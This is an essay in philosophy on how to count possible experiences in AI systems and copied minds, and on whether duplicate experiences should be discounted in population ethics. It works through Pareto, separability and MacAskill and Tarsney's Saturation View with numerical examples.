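Today's chatbots rely on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Whether they have any experiences is unknown. If they do, there are several candidates for what has them. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare this view with several others:

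- The model is the abstract function that its architecture and trained weights define. There is only one, however many machines run it.
- A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware does the work.
- A thread is a chain of virtual instances that continues even if the conversation switches to another model. This is Chalmers's choice.

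Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the other three. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results for use with later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, predicting what follows the 101st token involves 64,000 connections to these stored results. The results include something like intentions, such as a rhyme chosen before the model starts writing the line. A different model can't use them and has to process the transcript again, so Beckmann and Butlin think switching models probably brings in a new mind. They also take seriously two views based on personas, the stable characters that models adopt, one counting a persona separately in each conversation and the other counting it once across all of them.

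The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea that anything persists through a conversation, because ten different data centres might process ten successive exchanges. He compares this to seeing a new doctor at every appointment. Each has full notes from the last, but they are still different doctors. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that the comparison fails when every data centre runs the same model, because the successive machines are then functional duplicates and successive doctors are not. Keeling and Street conclude that a character with a mind can persist from one machine to the next, but they take no position on whether it is conscious.

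This debate is mostly about how many subjects there are. Counting subjects, like counting persons, doesn't settle *n*, because a single model might have a thousand identical experiences in a thousand identical conversations, or only one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is concerned with legal liability, doesn't settle *n* either. It counts AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. A thousand exact copies share the same beliefs and desires, so this method could treat them as one agent even if they have a thousand experiences. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, forecasts the number of AI systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. Using observable traits makes forecasting possible, but two systems can share all those traits without having the same experience.

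The hardware is also harder to divide than Bostrom's copper wires. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, explains that the same processor cores may handle different layers of a network and different users' requests in rapid succession. A single response may also run on several processors. No stable part of the machine belongs to one conversation the way a brain belongs to one person.

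Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, asks how many conscious minds there are when a cluster of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, interweaves the computations behind many chats. Suppose each computation would produce a conscious mind if it ran alone. The cluster might then contain many minds, or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

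Bostrom's test also doesn't settle whether two identical chats on one GPU cluster count separately. They do if all that matters is what would happen with different inputs, because changing one user's message would change only that user's reply. But Bostrom also describes his two insulated computers as each having a full set of parts, and the chats share theirs. In his copper-wire example, adding the insulation meets both conditions at once, but the chats meet only the first.

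### One model on three machines

Suppose a company runs one model on machines A, B and C. Eight users send the same question at the same moment, and all get the same reply because the company has turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words. A answers four of the users in one batch, and B answers the other four. To guard against errors, each machine performs every elementary calculation twice and merges the results immediately.

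One of the eight then asks a follow-up question, which goes to C, a new server. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a new server in this position usually rebuilds the stored results by processing the transcript again, because transferring them takes too many resources. C therefore repeats the computation behind the first reply before it starts on the second. The numerical differences are tiny, probably too small to change what the internal states represent.

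Assume that producing the first reply involves an experience worth one unit. How much is that experience worth in total?

| What we count | *n* | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machines | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Conversations | 8 | 8 | 3.17 | 1 |
| Runs, including C's repetition | 9 | 9 | 3.32 | 1 |
| Both calculations in every pair | 18 | 18 | 4.25 | 1 |

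Bostrom's answer about transistors rules out the last row, since the paired calculations merge at once. Shiller's option of at most one mind per cluster would fit the second row if each machine is its own cluster. The choice between eight and nine is less obvious. Beckmann and Butlin say that C might be hosting a new virtual instance or continuing the old one. Either way, any mental states that consist in these computations occur again on C, which favours nine if repeating the computation repeats the experience. But C processes the whole transcript in parallel, whereas A produced the reply one token at a time, and nobody knows whether the two would feel the same.

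For the same events, the linear total ranges from 1 to 18 and the logarithmic total from 1 to 4.25. The indicator total is the same in every row, but all three totals would be zero if interweaving the computations prevented any experience from occurring.

The company could also change the linear total without changing anything its users see. If its software detected that the eight questions were identical, computed the reply once and sent it to everyone, one run would replace the original eight. If the machines instead kept the paired calculations separate until the end of each reply, nine runs would count as eighteen by Bostrom's criterion, with almost no extra computing.

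Rebuilding the stored results has a larger effect in long conversations. Birch's example has ten exchanges in ten data centres. If each exchange is a different experience worth one unit, and each centre rebuilds everything before its own exchange, the first exchange is processed ten times, the second nine times, and so on, for a total of 55. Transferring the stored results would make the total ten. An objective that added up welfare over all runs would therefore score the wasteful arrangement higher, by 55 to 10. The logarithmic rule would also score it higher, by about 25 to 10, and the indicator rule would score both at 10.

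Bostrom's insulation would take even fewer resources. If a computer's components were thick enough to split into a thousand working strands, 999 sheets of insulation would turn one experience into a thousand. The strands could share the original current, since the strength of the signals doesn't affect the computation. The linear total would rise from 1 to 1,000 and the logarithmic total from 1 to about 10.

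*Moral patienthood of simulated minds allows uncountabe infinity of value*, a forum post, imagines an extreme case in which a hypervisor, a program that manages simulated computers called virtual machines, assigns a virtual machine to every real number. Identical machines can share one underlying computation, so finite hardware is enough. Someone looking only at the hypervisor's interface would count infinitely many minds, so both the linear and the logarithmic totals would be infinite. A critic in the discussion doubts that we have to interpret the program as running infinitely many simulations.

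The critic seems right, but we can't show it just by asking how each machine would have responded to a different input. If the hypervisor creates a separate computation whenever one virtual machine receives a different input, each machine could respond independently, just as each half of Bostrom's computer could. We have to require that the separate parts already exist to avoid the infinite count. This requirement would also make it harder to count the four identical chats on machine A as four, because they use the same processor cores.

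## What standard principles imply about copies and variety

MacAskill compares a world of very different people with an equally large world of copies of the best-off person among them. *The Saturation View* calls the first world Variety and the second Homogeneity, and specifies that the best lives in Variety are only modestly better than the worst. MacAskill prefers Variety, but two formal principles shared by almost every prominent theory of population ethics imply that Homogeneity is better.

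### Pareto, Anonymity and a short proof

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same individuals, and everyone is at least as well off in one as in the other and someone is better off, then that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Three lives are enough to show how the proof works.

1. Variety contains three different lives, worth 10, 9 and 8.
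2. Raise the lower two to 10 but keep all three lives different. Two people gain and nobody loses, so by Pareto the new world, Raised Variety, is better than Variety.
3. Homogeneity contains three copies of the life that was worth 10 to begin with. Like Raised Variety, it has three lives at 10, so by Anonymity the two are equally good.
4. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

| | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
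|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Raised Variety | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Homogeneity | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The linear rule gives no extra value to a life for being a copy. It ranks Raised Variety and Homogeneity as equally good, and it recommends copying a life only when the alternatives are worse.

The logarithmic and indicator rules are consistent with step 2 but not step 3, so they violate Anonymity. They also violate Pareto. Suppose Ann has a life worth 9 and Bob has a different one worth 9.5, and we could instead give them identical lives worth 10 each. Both would gain, but the value of the world would fall from 18.5 to 15.85 under the logarithmic rule and to 10 under the indicator rule. A milder discount on copies would still violate Pareto, but by a smaller margin. If a second copy counted for 99% of the first, moving two people from different lives worth 9.98 each to identical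 lives worth 10 each would lower the world's value from 19.96 to 19.9.

There is one way to keep both principles and still prefer Variety. Someone who reaches the indicator rule through Unification thinks that Homogeneity contains only one stream of experience. If the principles apply to streams, step 3 fails without any exception to Anonymity, because Homogeneity and Raised Variety contain different numbers of streams.

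Everyone else who discounts copies needs weaker principles. MacAskill's Fixed-Type Pareto covers only improvements that leave every life's type unchanged, and his Fixed-Type Anonymity covers only worlds that match in both welfare and types. A life can improve without changing type because his types leave out how well off somebody is. If types instead include everything an experience is like from the inside, a better experience is normally a new type, so the principles have to hold fixed which lives are copies of which. With that change, all three rules satisfy both principles. They are still impartial between people, since swapping Ann's life with Bob's makes no difference, and they count any improvement that doesn't create new copies as making the world better.

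MacAskill thinks we should have expected the unrestricted principles to fail. If nature had value in itself, a change that made everyone slightly better off but devastated the natural environment could make the world worse, which would also violate Pareto.

### Separability

A ranking of worlds is separable if people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Separability requires that, for any populations X and Y and any population Z that would exist either way, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y.

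Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, describe a parent who can either spend resources on a disabled child or have a second child. The parent's welfare is 6 either way. The first child's is 5 with help and 0 without it, and the second child's would be 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead. Total welfare is one unit higher with the second child, however well Euclid's life went. But average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average welfare, so its ranking depends on Euclid's welfare. Helping the first child is better if Euclid's welfare was 4 (an average of 5 against 4), while having the second is better if it was −10 (an average of 1/2 against 1/3).

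They distinguish three degrees of independence from people like Euclid:

- Same-number independence makes the welfare of unaffected people irrelevant when both options have the same population size.
- Utility independence makes it irrelevant even when population sizes differ.
- Existence independence makes it irrelevant whether unaffected people exist at all. This is separability in full.

Average utilitarianism satisfies only the weakest of these principles, and rules that discount copies don't satisfy even that one. Suppose we can create either a garden experience worth 10 or a seaside experience worth 9, and one other person exists in either case. If that person is having an unrelated experience worth 5, creating the garden experience gives the higher total under every rule, 15 to 14. If that person is already having the same garden experience, creating the seaside experience gives the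 higher total, 19 to 15.85 under the logarithmic rule and 19 to 10 under the indicator rule.

Separability implies that *g* is linear. Suppose *k* copies of an experience worth *v* already exist. One more adds *v* × (*g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)), while a new experience worth *w* adds *w*. When *k* is zero, the copy is the better addition exactly when *v* is greater than *w*. Under separability, the existing copies can't affect which addition is better, so the same must hold at every *k*. If new experiences can have values as close to *v* as we like, this requires *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*) to always be 1, so *g*(*n*) = *n*.

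### The theorem

That argument starts from a formula that already adds values across types. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proved a more general result, which doesn't assume addition at the outset. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, list the assumptions it needs besides separability: Pareto, Anonymity, completeness (we can compare any two worlds) and continuity (small changes in welfare don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking). Any ranking that satisfies them all has the form

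world value = sum over lives of *f*(*u*) − *f*(*c*)

Here *u* is a person's lifetime welfare, *f* is a function that rises with welfare, and *c* is the critical level, the welfare at which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse. The total view sets *f*(*u*) = *u* and *c* = 0. Critical-level utilitarianism keeps the same *f* but allows other values of *c*. These are usually positive, which means a life must be better than barely worth living to improve the world. MacAskill mentions only these two views, but the family also includes prioritarianism, where *f* flattens as welfare rises, so gains to the worse off count for more. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derive the same family even in a model where birth dates and lengths of life vary, using the axiom that the welfare of the dead is irrelevant.

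In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain why separability leads to addition, using a fixed population of three, Ann, Bob and Cat, who want apples, bananas and coconuts respectively. They take a small amount of apple for Ann as the unit, then divide Bob's bananas and Cat's coconuts into portions that each do as much good as that piece of apple. Separability ensures that the value of Bob's next portion doesn't depend on what Cat has, so the divisions stay valid whatever the others hold. We can then convert everyone's fruit into an equally valuable amount of apple for Ann, and compare any two worlds by counting portions.

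The critical level, *c*, is the welfare at which adding one person to a world leaves it exactly as good as before. The addition doesn't affect the existing people, so separability implies that this level is the same in every world.

The formula does not refer to types. Each life in Homogeneity is at least as good as its counterpart in Variety, so every theory in the family ranks Homogeneity higher, even with a positive critical level. MacAskill accepts this and concludes that we must reject separability.

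### Egyptians, aliens and colonists

Giving up separability invites a well-known objection, which Tarsney and colleagues trace to Jeff McMahan. They trace the standard illustration to Parfit: on the average view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Blackorby and colleagues describe a group of people who leave Earth, settle a distant planet and lose all contact. It seems the colonists should be able to decide what is best without knowing how many people still live on Earth.

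Suppose the colonists are considering running the garden program. Under the linear rule they need to know only what resources it takes and how good it is, while under the logarithmic rule they also need to know how often anyone on Earth has run it. If people there have run it a million times, the colonists' run adds about 0.0000014 units instead of 1. The colonists have no way to find out how often it has been run. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the economist Marcus Fleming defended separability partly because it lets us disregard our ignorance about parts of the world we cannot affect, such as the lives of any Martians.

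Unification doesn't help with this. Its defenders can say they add up experiences separably, but the colonists would still have to know whether Earth had run the program, because that determines whether their run creates an experience.

Under rules that discount only exact copies, the Egyptians' happiness matters only if some Egyptian had exactly the experience we are considering creating, which is unlikely. MacAskill also imagines that someone has already made trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society. He finds it natural to think that this matters when we choose between making another replica and making something new. The objection is much weaker in this case, because anyone who prefers Variety will probably agree with him.

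Tarsney and colleagues, who press the objection against a different theory, grant that some failures of separability are more reasonable than others. For example, someone might object to inequality only between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. The welfare of a child's neighbours would then be relevant to whether to have the child, which isn't absurd as the Egyptian case is. So a defender of discounting could argue that being copies of one another is a morally significant relationship. This relationship would be odd, since the copies never interact, and Tarsney and colleagues consider unreachable aliens as irrelevant as Egyptians. MacAskill speculates that it might be the relationship Parfit thought mattered in survival. Parfit required psychological continuity through a causal chain. If we drop the causal requirement, which many people will want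 to keep, a distant duplicate is in some sense a continuation of you, and a discount among duplicates is more like a discount within one life.

### Large background populations

Separability might matter less in practice than in theory. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when enough unaffected people exist, many theories that don't simply add up the value of lives agree with theories that do.

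In one of their examples, ten billion people have welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. Average utilitarianism prefers to raise the existing people, however many new ones we could create, because the new people can't bring the average above 1.5. But if there are also 10^17 background lives with an average welfare of zero, creating 100 billion new people raises the overall average about fifteen times as much as improving the existing ten billion lives. In a population of *N* with average welfare *c*, one more life at welfare *w* changes the average by about (*w* − *c*)/*N*. When *N* is enormous, both *N* and *c* stay practically constant, so the effects of separate lives add up, just as on a critical-level view with critical level *c*.

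A background this large is realistic, since Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. However, a theory that gives geometrically shrinking weights to better-off people approaches absolute priority for the worse off instead of becoming additive.

The theorems don't show whether a large background would also make the logarithmic rule behave like the linear rule, because Tarsney and Thomas describe a population only by how many lives it has at each level of welfare. In their notation Raised Variety and Homogeneity are the same population, so no theory they consider could rank one above the other. We can still calculate the answer from the formula for *g*. The table compares adding 1,000 copies of one experience worth 10 with adding 1,000 different experiences worth 9 each.

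| Background | Addition | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies of these types | 1,000 copies | 10,000 | 99.7 | 10 |
| No copies of these types | 1,000 different | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| A million copies of each type | 1,000 copies | 10,000 | 0.0144 | 0 |
| A million copies of each type | 1,000 different | 9,000 | 0.0130 | 0 |

The size of the background population makes no difference if it contains none of the types at stake. For example, the mammals of the last 66 million years may well change what an average utilitarian should do, but their number doesn't matter here because none of their experiences was a copy of the garden run.

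If the background contains a million copies of every type at stake, the logarithmic rule ranks the options as the linear rule would. When *K* copies already exist, *m* more add about *v* × *m*/(*K* × 0.69) if *m* is much smaller than *K*, which is proportional to *m*, as on the linear rule. But the two rules agree only if *K* is the same for every type. Each new copy of a rarer type gets proportionally more weight. A type missing from the background keeps its full value, so a single new experience worth 9 would add more than 600 times as much as the thousand extra copies.

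The indicator rule never comes to agree with the linear rule, because once every type of experience at stake exists, the indicator rule is indifferent between all the options. So the dispute about copies still matters despite Tarsney and Thomas's result, except perhaps to someone who holds an unbounded or saturating rule and believes that the universe already contains vast and roughly equal numbers of every experience we could create.

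### Who benefits from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better. In a comment published in Forethought's newsletter, he points out that replacing Homogeneity with Variety gives somebody a worse life for the sake of a more varied universe, and no one else benefits. Thornley adds that even someone who chose Variety wouldn't care about the variety if they had to live in that universe. He cites Bostrom's remark that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

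The same thing happens with the two garden computers, without anyone being made worse off. If we replace the second garden run with an equally good seaside run, nobody's experience gets better, and neither simulated person will ever hear of the other. Yet the world's value rises from 1.585 to 2 units under the logarithmic rule and from 1 to 2 under the indicator rule.

The conflict is sharper with gambles. Suppose Ann and Bob will each have either the garden experience or the seaside experience. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides which experience they both have, and it is worth 10 to each of them. Under the second, the toss decides who has which, and each experience is worth only 9. Each person has an even chance of garden or seaside under either plan, so both prefer the first, where the experiences are better. But the second plan scores higher under both the logarithmic rule (18 to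 15.85) and the indicator rule (18 to 10). This violates a principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Ex-Ante Pareto, on which a prospect that is better for everyone is better overall. Some philosophers reject this principle for gambles and keep Pareto for certain outcomes, but a discount for copies violates Pareto even when nothing is uncertain.

In a reply to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that preferring Variety is "a claim about the pattern of value in the world," not a claim that it is better for everyone who lives there. He adds that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond their effect on people's welfare. That is true, but many total utilitarians are happy to reject such value.

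A stronger reply to the objection that nobody feels the similarity between two strangers' experiences is that nobody feels a total either. If a billion people are each mildly happy, no one experiences a billion units of happiness. Total utilitarians can answer that every unit in the sum belongs to someone, whereas the similarity belongs to neither stranger. But the decision to add the units, rather than average them or give priority to the worst off, isn't part of anyone's experience. So total utilitarians can't base their objection on the principle that a theory of value may use only what people feel.

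It also can't be that every improvement must benefit somebody. Blackorby and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to say a person gains by coming into existence, since if they hadn't, there would be nobody to be worse off. Total utilitarians still count a new happy life as an improvement. And if Variety and Homogeneity contain entirely different people, choosing Variety doesn't make anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

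Equality is another pattern that people may not feel. Many of us think it is bad if one population is much worse off than another, even if the two never meet. This comparison helps only against people who value equality for its own sake, and it is imperfect. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a theory that subtracts a penalty for inequality from total welfare. If the penalty is small enough, making somebody better off always improves the world, even when it increases inequality. A discount for exact copies lacks that property however small it is, as the example with the 99% discount showed. I think this is the most serious form of Thornley's complaint because it concerns real losses to people, not just the idea of a pattern.

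### Variety within one life

MacAskill's other reply starts from a choice about a single, extraordinarily long life. You can either repeat the best possible moment again and again or have a wide range of wonderful experiences. He expects most people to choose the range, even if they knew they would never get bored. Utilitarians often say that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. If so, MacAskill argues, what is true within a life should be true across lives. A person in Variety could complain about not having the best life, but we don't take the same complaint seriously when it is made on behalf of a moment in the varied life.

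His prediction about most people is plausible, but he cites no survey. The choice is also hard to imagine correctly, because the repeated moments can be exact copies only if none includes a memory of the others. The loss of memory, growth and lasting relationships may be what puts people off, and losing these would make the life worse for the person living it.

Variety within a life can benefit the person living it, but nobody lives through all the lives in a varied universe. MacAskill tries to extend the preference for variety from one life to many with a thought experiment used by C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, in which you judge a world by imagining that you will live every life in it. Someone who expected to do so might well choose Variety. But in the economist John Harsanyi's version, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, the observer has an equal chance of being any one person. That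 observer would choose Homogeneity, which guarantees the best life, over Variety, which offers a lottery between the best life and worse ones. Both versions are impartial, so impartiality alone doesn't justify extending the preference for variety from one life to many.

### Welfare that depends on other people

The case for monoculture also assumes that copying a person copies their welfare, which one commenter in Forethought's newsletter denies. If everyone in Homogeneity is a duplicate of the best-off person in Variety, then that person's friends and family don't exist there, and everyone is deceived about their closest relationships. On theories where welfare depends on satisfying preferences or on having goods such as real friendship, the copies would be much worse off than the original. Without the deception, they live among duplicates of themselves and are probably less happy. Either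 way, Homogeneity could not exist as MacAskill describes it, with everyone at the top level of welfare.

People may be better off when those around them are varied, which would explain a preference for varied worlds without any discount for copies. In the formula, a person's surroundings would affect *v*, and *g* would stay linear. A reader who replied to MacAskill made a similar suggestion and pointed out that it leaves separability intact, because the people around you affect how well off you are but not how much your welfare counts.

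The suggestion doesn't apply if welfare consists entirely in how experiences feel, because a deceived copy feels exactly what the original felt. It also applies only to copies of single people. A program could simulate a whole town, and a thousand runs of it would contain a thousand sets of real friendships. The same reader accepts that we could fill the universe with such units, and doesn't find endless copies of an improved Earth obviously worse than a more diverse world. But Dai's hundred simulations were copies of an entire human world, with every relationship intact, and Dai still felt that the other ninety-nine added little.

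## Near-copies and the Saturation View

Exact copies are easy to avoid making. Suppose the owner of the two garden computers accepts the indicator rule, sees that the second run adds nothing, and changes one flower in the second garden to a slightly different red. The two runs now produce experiences of different types, so under the rule the second is worth as much as the first. The person in the second garden is no happier than before and probably wouldn't notice the change.

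The logarithmic rule has the same flaw. A thousand exact runs of the garden are worth 9.97 units, but a thousand runs with a different shade of flower each time are worth 1,000, the same as under the linear rule. We call this the one-bit problem, because changing a single bit of the program's data might change the shade. A trivial variant is a near-copy that somebody makes only so that it counts as a new type.

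Trivial variants defeat the purpose of discounting copies, because anyone who finds a billion identical gardens dreary will find a billion gardens with slightly different flowers about as dreary. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says he spent some time trying to base a theory on Unification, but found that its ideal future was a huge number of lives that differed only in tiny, unimportant details. Similarly, Kent thinks that if we told an AI only that identical lives have no independent value, it would probably make small, easily implemented variations on a single life.

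Kent's argument starts from emulations with minor glitches. For example, a pixel of the visual field is briefly the wrong shade once or twice in a simulated life, with no later consequences. Such a glitch would barely change the value of your own life. Kent thinks something similar is true of groups of lives, so *N* emulations with different glitches are worth almost exactly as much as *N* perfect ones. Even a lifelong change in how red things look shouldn't matter much if it affects nothing else.

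This argument shows only that copies and near-copies need similar treatment, not that copies deserve a discount. The linear rule already treats them similarly. Someone who is sure that two barely different people both count in full could use the same argument to conclude that two exact copies do too.

### A chain of gardens

We can't fix the indicator rule by treating experiences as one type whenever they are too similar to tell apart, because that would put obviously different experiences in the same type. Imagine a row of 1,001 gardens. The flower is red in the first and yellow in the last, and each garden's flower is so close in colour to the next that nobody could tell the two apart. The first garden would then be of the same type as the second, the second as the third, and so on to the end of the row, so the first and last gardens would be of the same type even though they are obviously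 different.

We could instead draw boundaries, say after every hundredth garden. Gardens 1 and 100 would then count as the same type and gardens 100 and 101 as different types, although 100 and 101 are far more alike. Nothing in the experiences marks where a boundary should go. And if any difference, however small, makes a new type, we are back to the one-bit problem.

A believer in Unification might insist on a sharp boundary, since there is either one experience or two. But they could soften it by drawing on Bostrom's partly separate circuits and saying that two runs share everything except the flower.

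The remaining option is to let the discount fade as experiences become less alike. A commenter on the forum post *The Reified Referent* reaches this view by imagining a hundred identical experiences, each then altered by one pixel. It would be strange if their total worth jumped from that of one experience to that of a hundred. The commenter finds it more plausible that such trivial changes add a trivial amount of weight and that larger differences add more.

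*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) offers one way to do the arithmetic. It treats an AI's identity as a pattern of information and proposes that the AI should care about any being in proportion to how much of the pattern that being carries. In the simplest version, the pattern consists of independent pieces, and all the beings that carry a piece split the credit for it equally. If the pattern has 100 equally informative pieces and the AI makes an exact copy of itself, each gets 50% of the credit. If the copy lacks one piece, the split changes only slightly, to 50.5% for the original and 49.5% for the near-copy.

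Hendrycks's formula describes what one AI has reason to care about, and it would be a poor measure of how good a world is. The shares never add up to more than 100%, so adding a copy reduces the original's share. An AI with a wellbeing of 10 scores 10 when it is alone. If someone then creates an exact copy with a wellbeing of 0.1, the score falls to 5.05, even though nobody is worse off and the copy is mildly happy.

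### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill and Tarsney's theory also reduces the discount gradually, but it never counts an extra happy experience as making the world worse. *The Saturation View* explains the theory with a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each hue is a type of experience. Each good experience sends current to the light above its hue and to the lights nearby, and the more current a light already has, the less any extra current brightens it. The aim is to light up as much of the wheel as possible.

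The calculation has five steps:

1. Arrange all possible types in a space, with similar types close together. How good an experience feels is not part of its type, so a dull bicycle ride and a delightful one can sit at the same point.
2. Let each experience add "intensity" at its own point, in proportion to its welfare, and a smaller amount at nearby points.
3. At each point, add up the intensity from all experiences. Keep separate totals for good and bad ones.
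4. Convert each total into "illumination" with a function that rises ever more slowly toward 1, and multiply the result by a cap, which is the most value that point can contribute.
5. Add up the results over the whole space and subtract the bad from the good.

In symbols, the value of a world *w* is

*V*(*w*) = ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*)

where both integrals run over the whole space of types, *T*, and

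*I*⁺(*s*) = sum over good experiences *i* of *f*(*uᵢ*) × *κ*(*d*(*tᵢ*, *s*) / *R*(*uᵢ*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | A point in *T*, that is, a type |
| *tᵢ*, *uᵢ* | The type and the welfare of experience *i* |
| *d*(*tᵢ*, *s*) | The distance between two types, which is small if they are alike |
| *R*(*uᵢ*) | The reach of an experience. It may grow with welfare, up to a fixed maximum |
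| *κ* | The falloff. It equals 1 at the experience's own type and drops to 0 at the limit of its reach |
| *f* | A function that turns welfare into intensity. By default, the two are equal |
| *I*⁺(*s*), *I*⁻(*s*) | The total intensity at *s* from good and from bad experiences. *I*⁻ has the same form as *I*⁺ and uses the size of the negative welfare |
| *φ* | The saturation function, which starts at 0, bends downward and approaches 1 |
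| *C*(*s*) | The cap at *s*. The caps have a finite total over the whole space |
| *μ* | The measure, which gives the size of each region of the space |

The formula *v* × *g*(*n*) discounts the number of copies but puts no limit on *v*. The Saturation View applies *φ* to the total welfare at a point, so one experience worth 10 has the same effect as ten copies worth 1 each, if their reach is the same. It therefore discounts extreme happiness in a single being as well as repetition.

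The Utility Monster is Robert Nozick's imaginary creature that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that utilitarians should apparently give it everything. Kent remarks that discounting similar lives strengthens the monster's claim, because we resemble one another and the monster is unique. Under the Saturation View, however, the monster soon fills the small region it can reach, so further resources do more good elsewhere.

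### A world with nine cells

*The Saturation View* includes a toy model with nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are for experiences with substantial welfare, and the centre cell is for experiences barely better or worse than nothing. An experience in an outer cell divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. An experience in the centre affects only the centre. The saturation function is *x*/(*x* + 1), which keeps each cell's value below a cap of 1, so every world is worth less than 9.

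If a world has a total welfare of 36 and all of it belongs to one type in the middle of an edge, the welfare spreads over six cells, giving each an intensity of 6. Each cell contributes 6/7, so the world is worth 6 × 6/7, or about 5.14. Adding more copies can bring this value closer to 6, but it can never reach 6.

Dividing the 36 units equally among the eight outer types gives each type 4.5. A corner type spreads its 4.5 units over four cells, so each cell gets 1.125, while an edge type spreads them over six, so each gets 0.75.

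- A corner cell receives 1.125 from itself and 0.75 from each of two edge types, for a total of 2.625.
- An edge cell receives 0.75 from itself, 1.125 from each of two corner types and 0.75 from each of two other edge types, for a total of 4.5.
- The centre cell receives 1.125 from each of the four corner types and 0.75 from each of the four edge types, for a total of 7.5.

| Cells | Intensity, *x* | *x*/(*x* + 1) | Number of cells | Value |
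|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 2.625 | 0.724 | 4 | 2.897 |
| Edges | 4.5 | 0.818 | 4 | 3.273 |
| Centre | 7.5 | 0.882 | 1 | 0.882 |
| Whole world | | | 9 | 7.05 |

The same amount of happiness is worth about 37% more when it is spread out.

Suppose all 36 units in the model are in the left-hand edge type, and we can create one more experience worth 6. Another copy adds about 0.11 to the world's value. A near-copy, in the corner type just above, adds about 0.10, because every type it contributes to is already nearly saturated. An experience in the right-hand edge type adds about 1.55. Switching from a copy to a near-copy gains nothing, so the one-bit problem disappears.

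The view rewards coverage of the space, which isn't the same as having many types. If we put 9 units in each of the four edge types and leave the corners empty, the world is worth about 7.13, slightly more than with all eight types. With 18 units in each of two opposite edge types, it is worth 7.07, also slightly more than with all eight.

### How soon does the discount begin?

The discount in the toy model is larger than MacAskill intends. With *x*/(*x* + 1), the second of two experiences worth 1 at the same point adds only a third as much as the first. He thinks two blissful clones are much better than one, so he proposes two defaults for the full theory that make the discount negligible in small populations.

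Under the first, "tiny reach," each experience lights only a very small part of the space. Small populations then rarely overlap, and when they don't overlap at all, their values add up. Under the second, "soft saturation," illumination rises almost in proportion to the number of similar experiences until that number is very large. One function that does this is *x*/(1 + *x*^*k*)^(1/*k*). With *k* = 10, it is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it reaches half its maximum. MacAskill suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to reach that halfway point.

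If the discount begins only after trillions of copies, as it does under these defaults, Dai's hundred simulations are worth almost exactly a hundred times as much as one. On the Saturation View, keeping one copy for certain is then worth almost the same as a 1% chance of keeping all hundred. The view agrees with the linear rule here and in nearly every other case with few copies, so it doesn't support Kent and Dai's intuition that the *second* copy adds little.

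### The Repugnant Conclusion

The Repugnant Conclusion is Parfit's name for the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. The linear rule implies it. For example, nine lives worth 10 each have a total value of 90, while 901 lives worth 0.1 each have a total value of 90.1.

The logarithmic rule still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but only with far more copies. Nine copies of a life worth 10 have a value of 10 × log2(10), or about 33.2. For *m* copies of a life worth 0.1 to be better, 0.1 × log2(1 + *m*) must be greater than 10 × log2(10). This means log2(1 + *m*) must be more than 100 × log2(10), so *m* must be more than 10^100 − 1. No one will ever face this choice, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, but the Repugnant Conclusion concerns what a rule implies in principle.

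Trivial differences between the barely good lives reduce the number needed. If each differs from the others by one pixel, the logarithmic rule gives each its full 0.1, so 333 are enough. Even the indicator rule ranks 101 such variants (worth 10.1) above nine copies of the excellent life (worth 10), because it limits the value of each type but not the number of types.

A commenter in Forethought's newsletter asks why MacAskill uses a ceiling when a logarithm also gives diminishing returns. The commenter sees that an unbounded function lets the Repugnant Conclusion return at larger numbers, but suspects that any limit on brightness is "in the eye and not the territory," since one more happy person is always good news. Valuing variety doesn't settle this, because someone can prefer a varied world to a monoculture and still deny that there is a maximum. The main reason to accept the ceiling is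 that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

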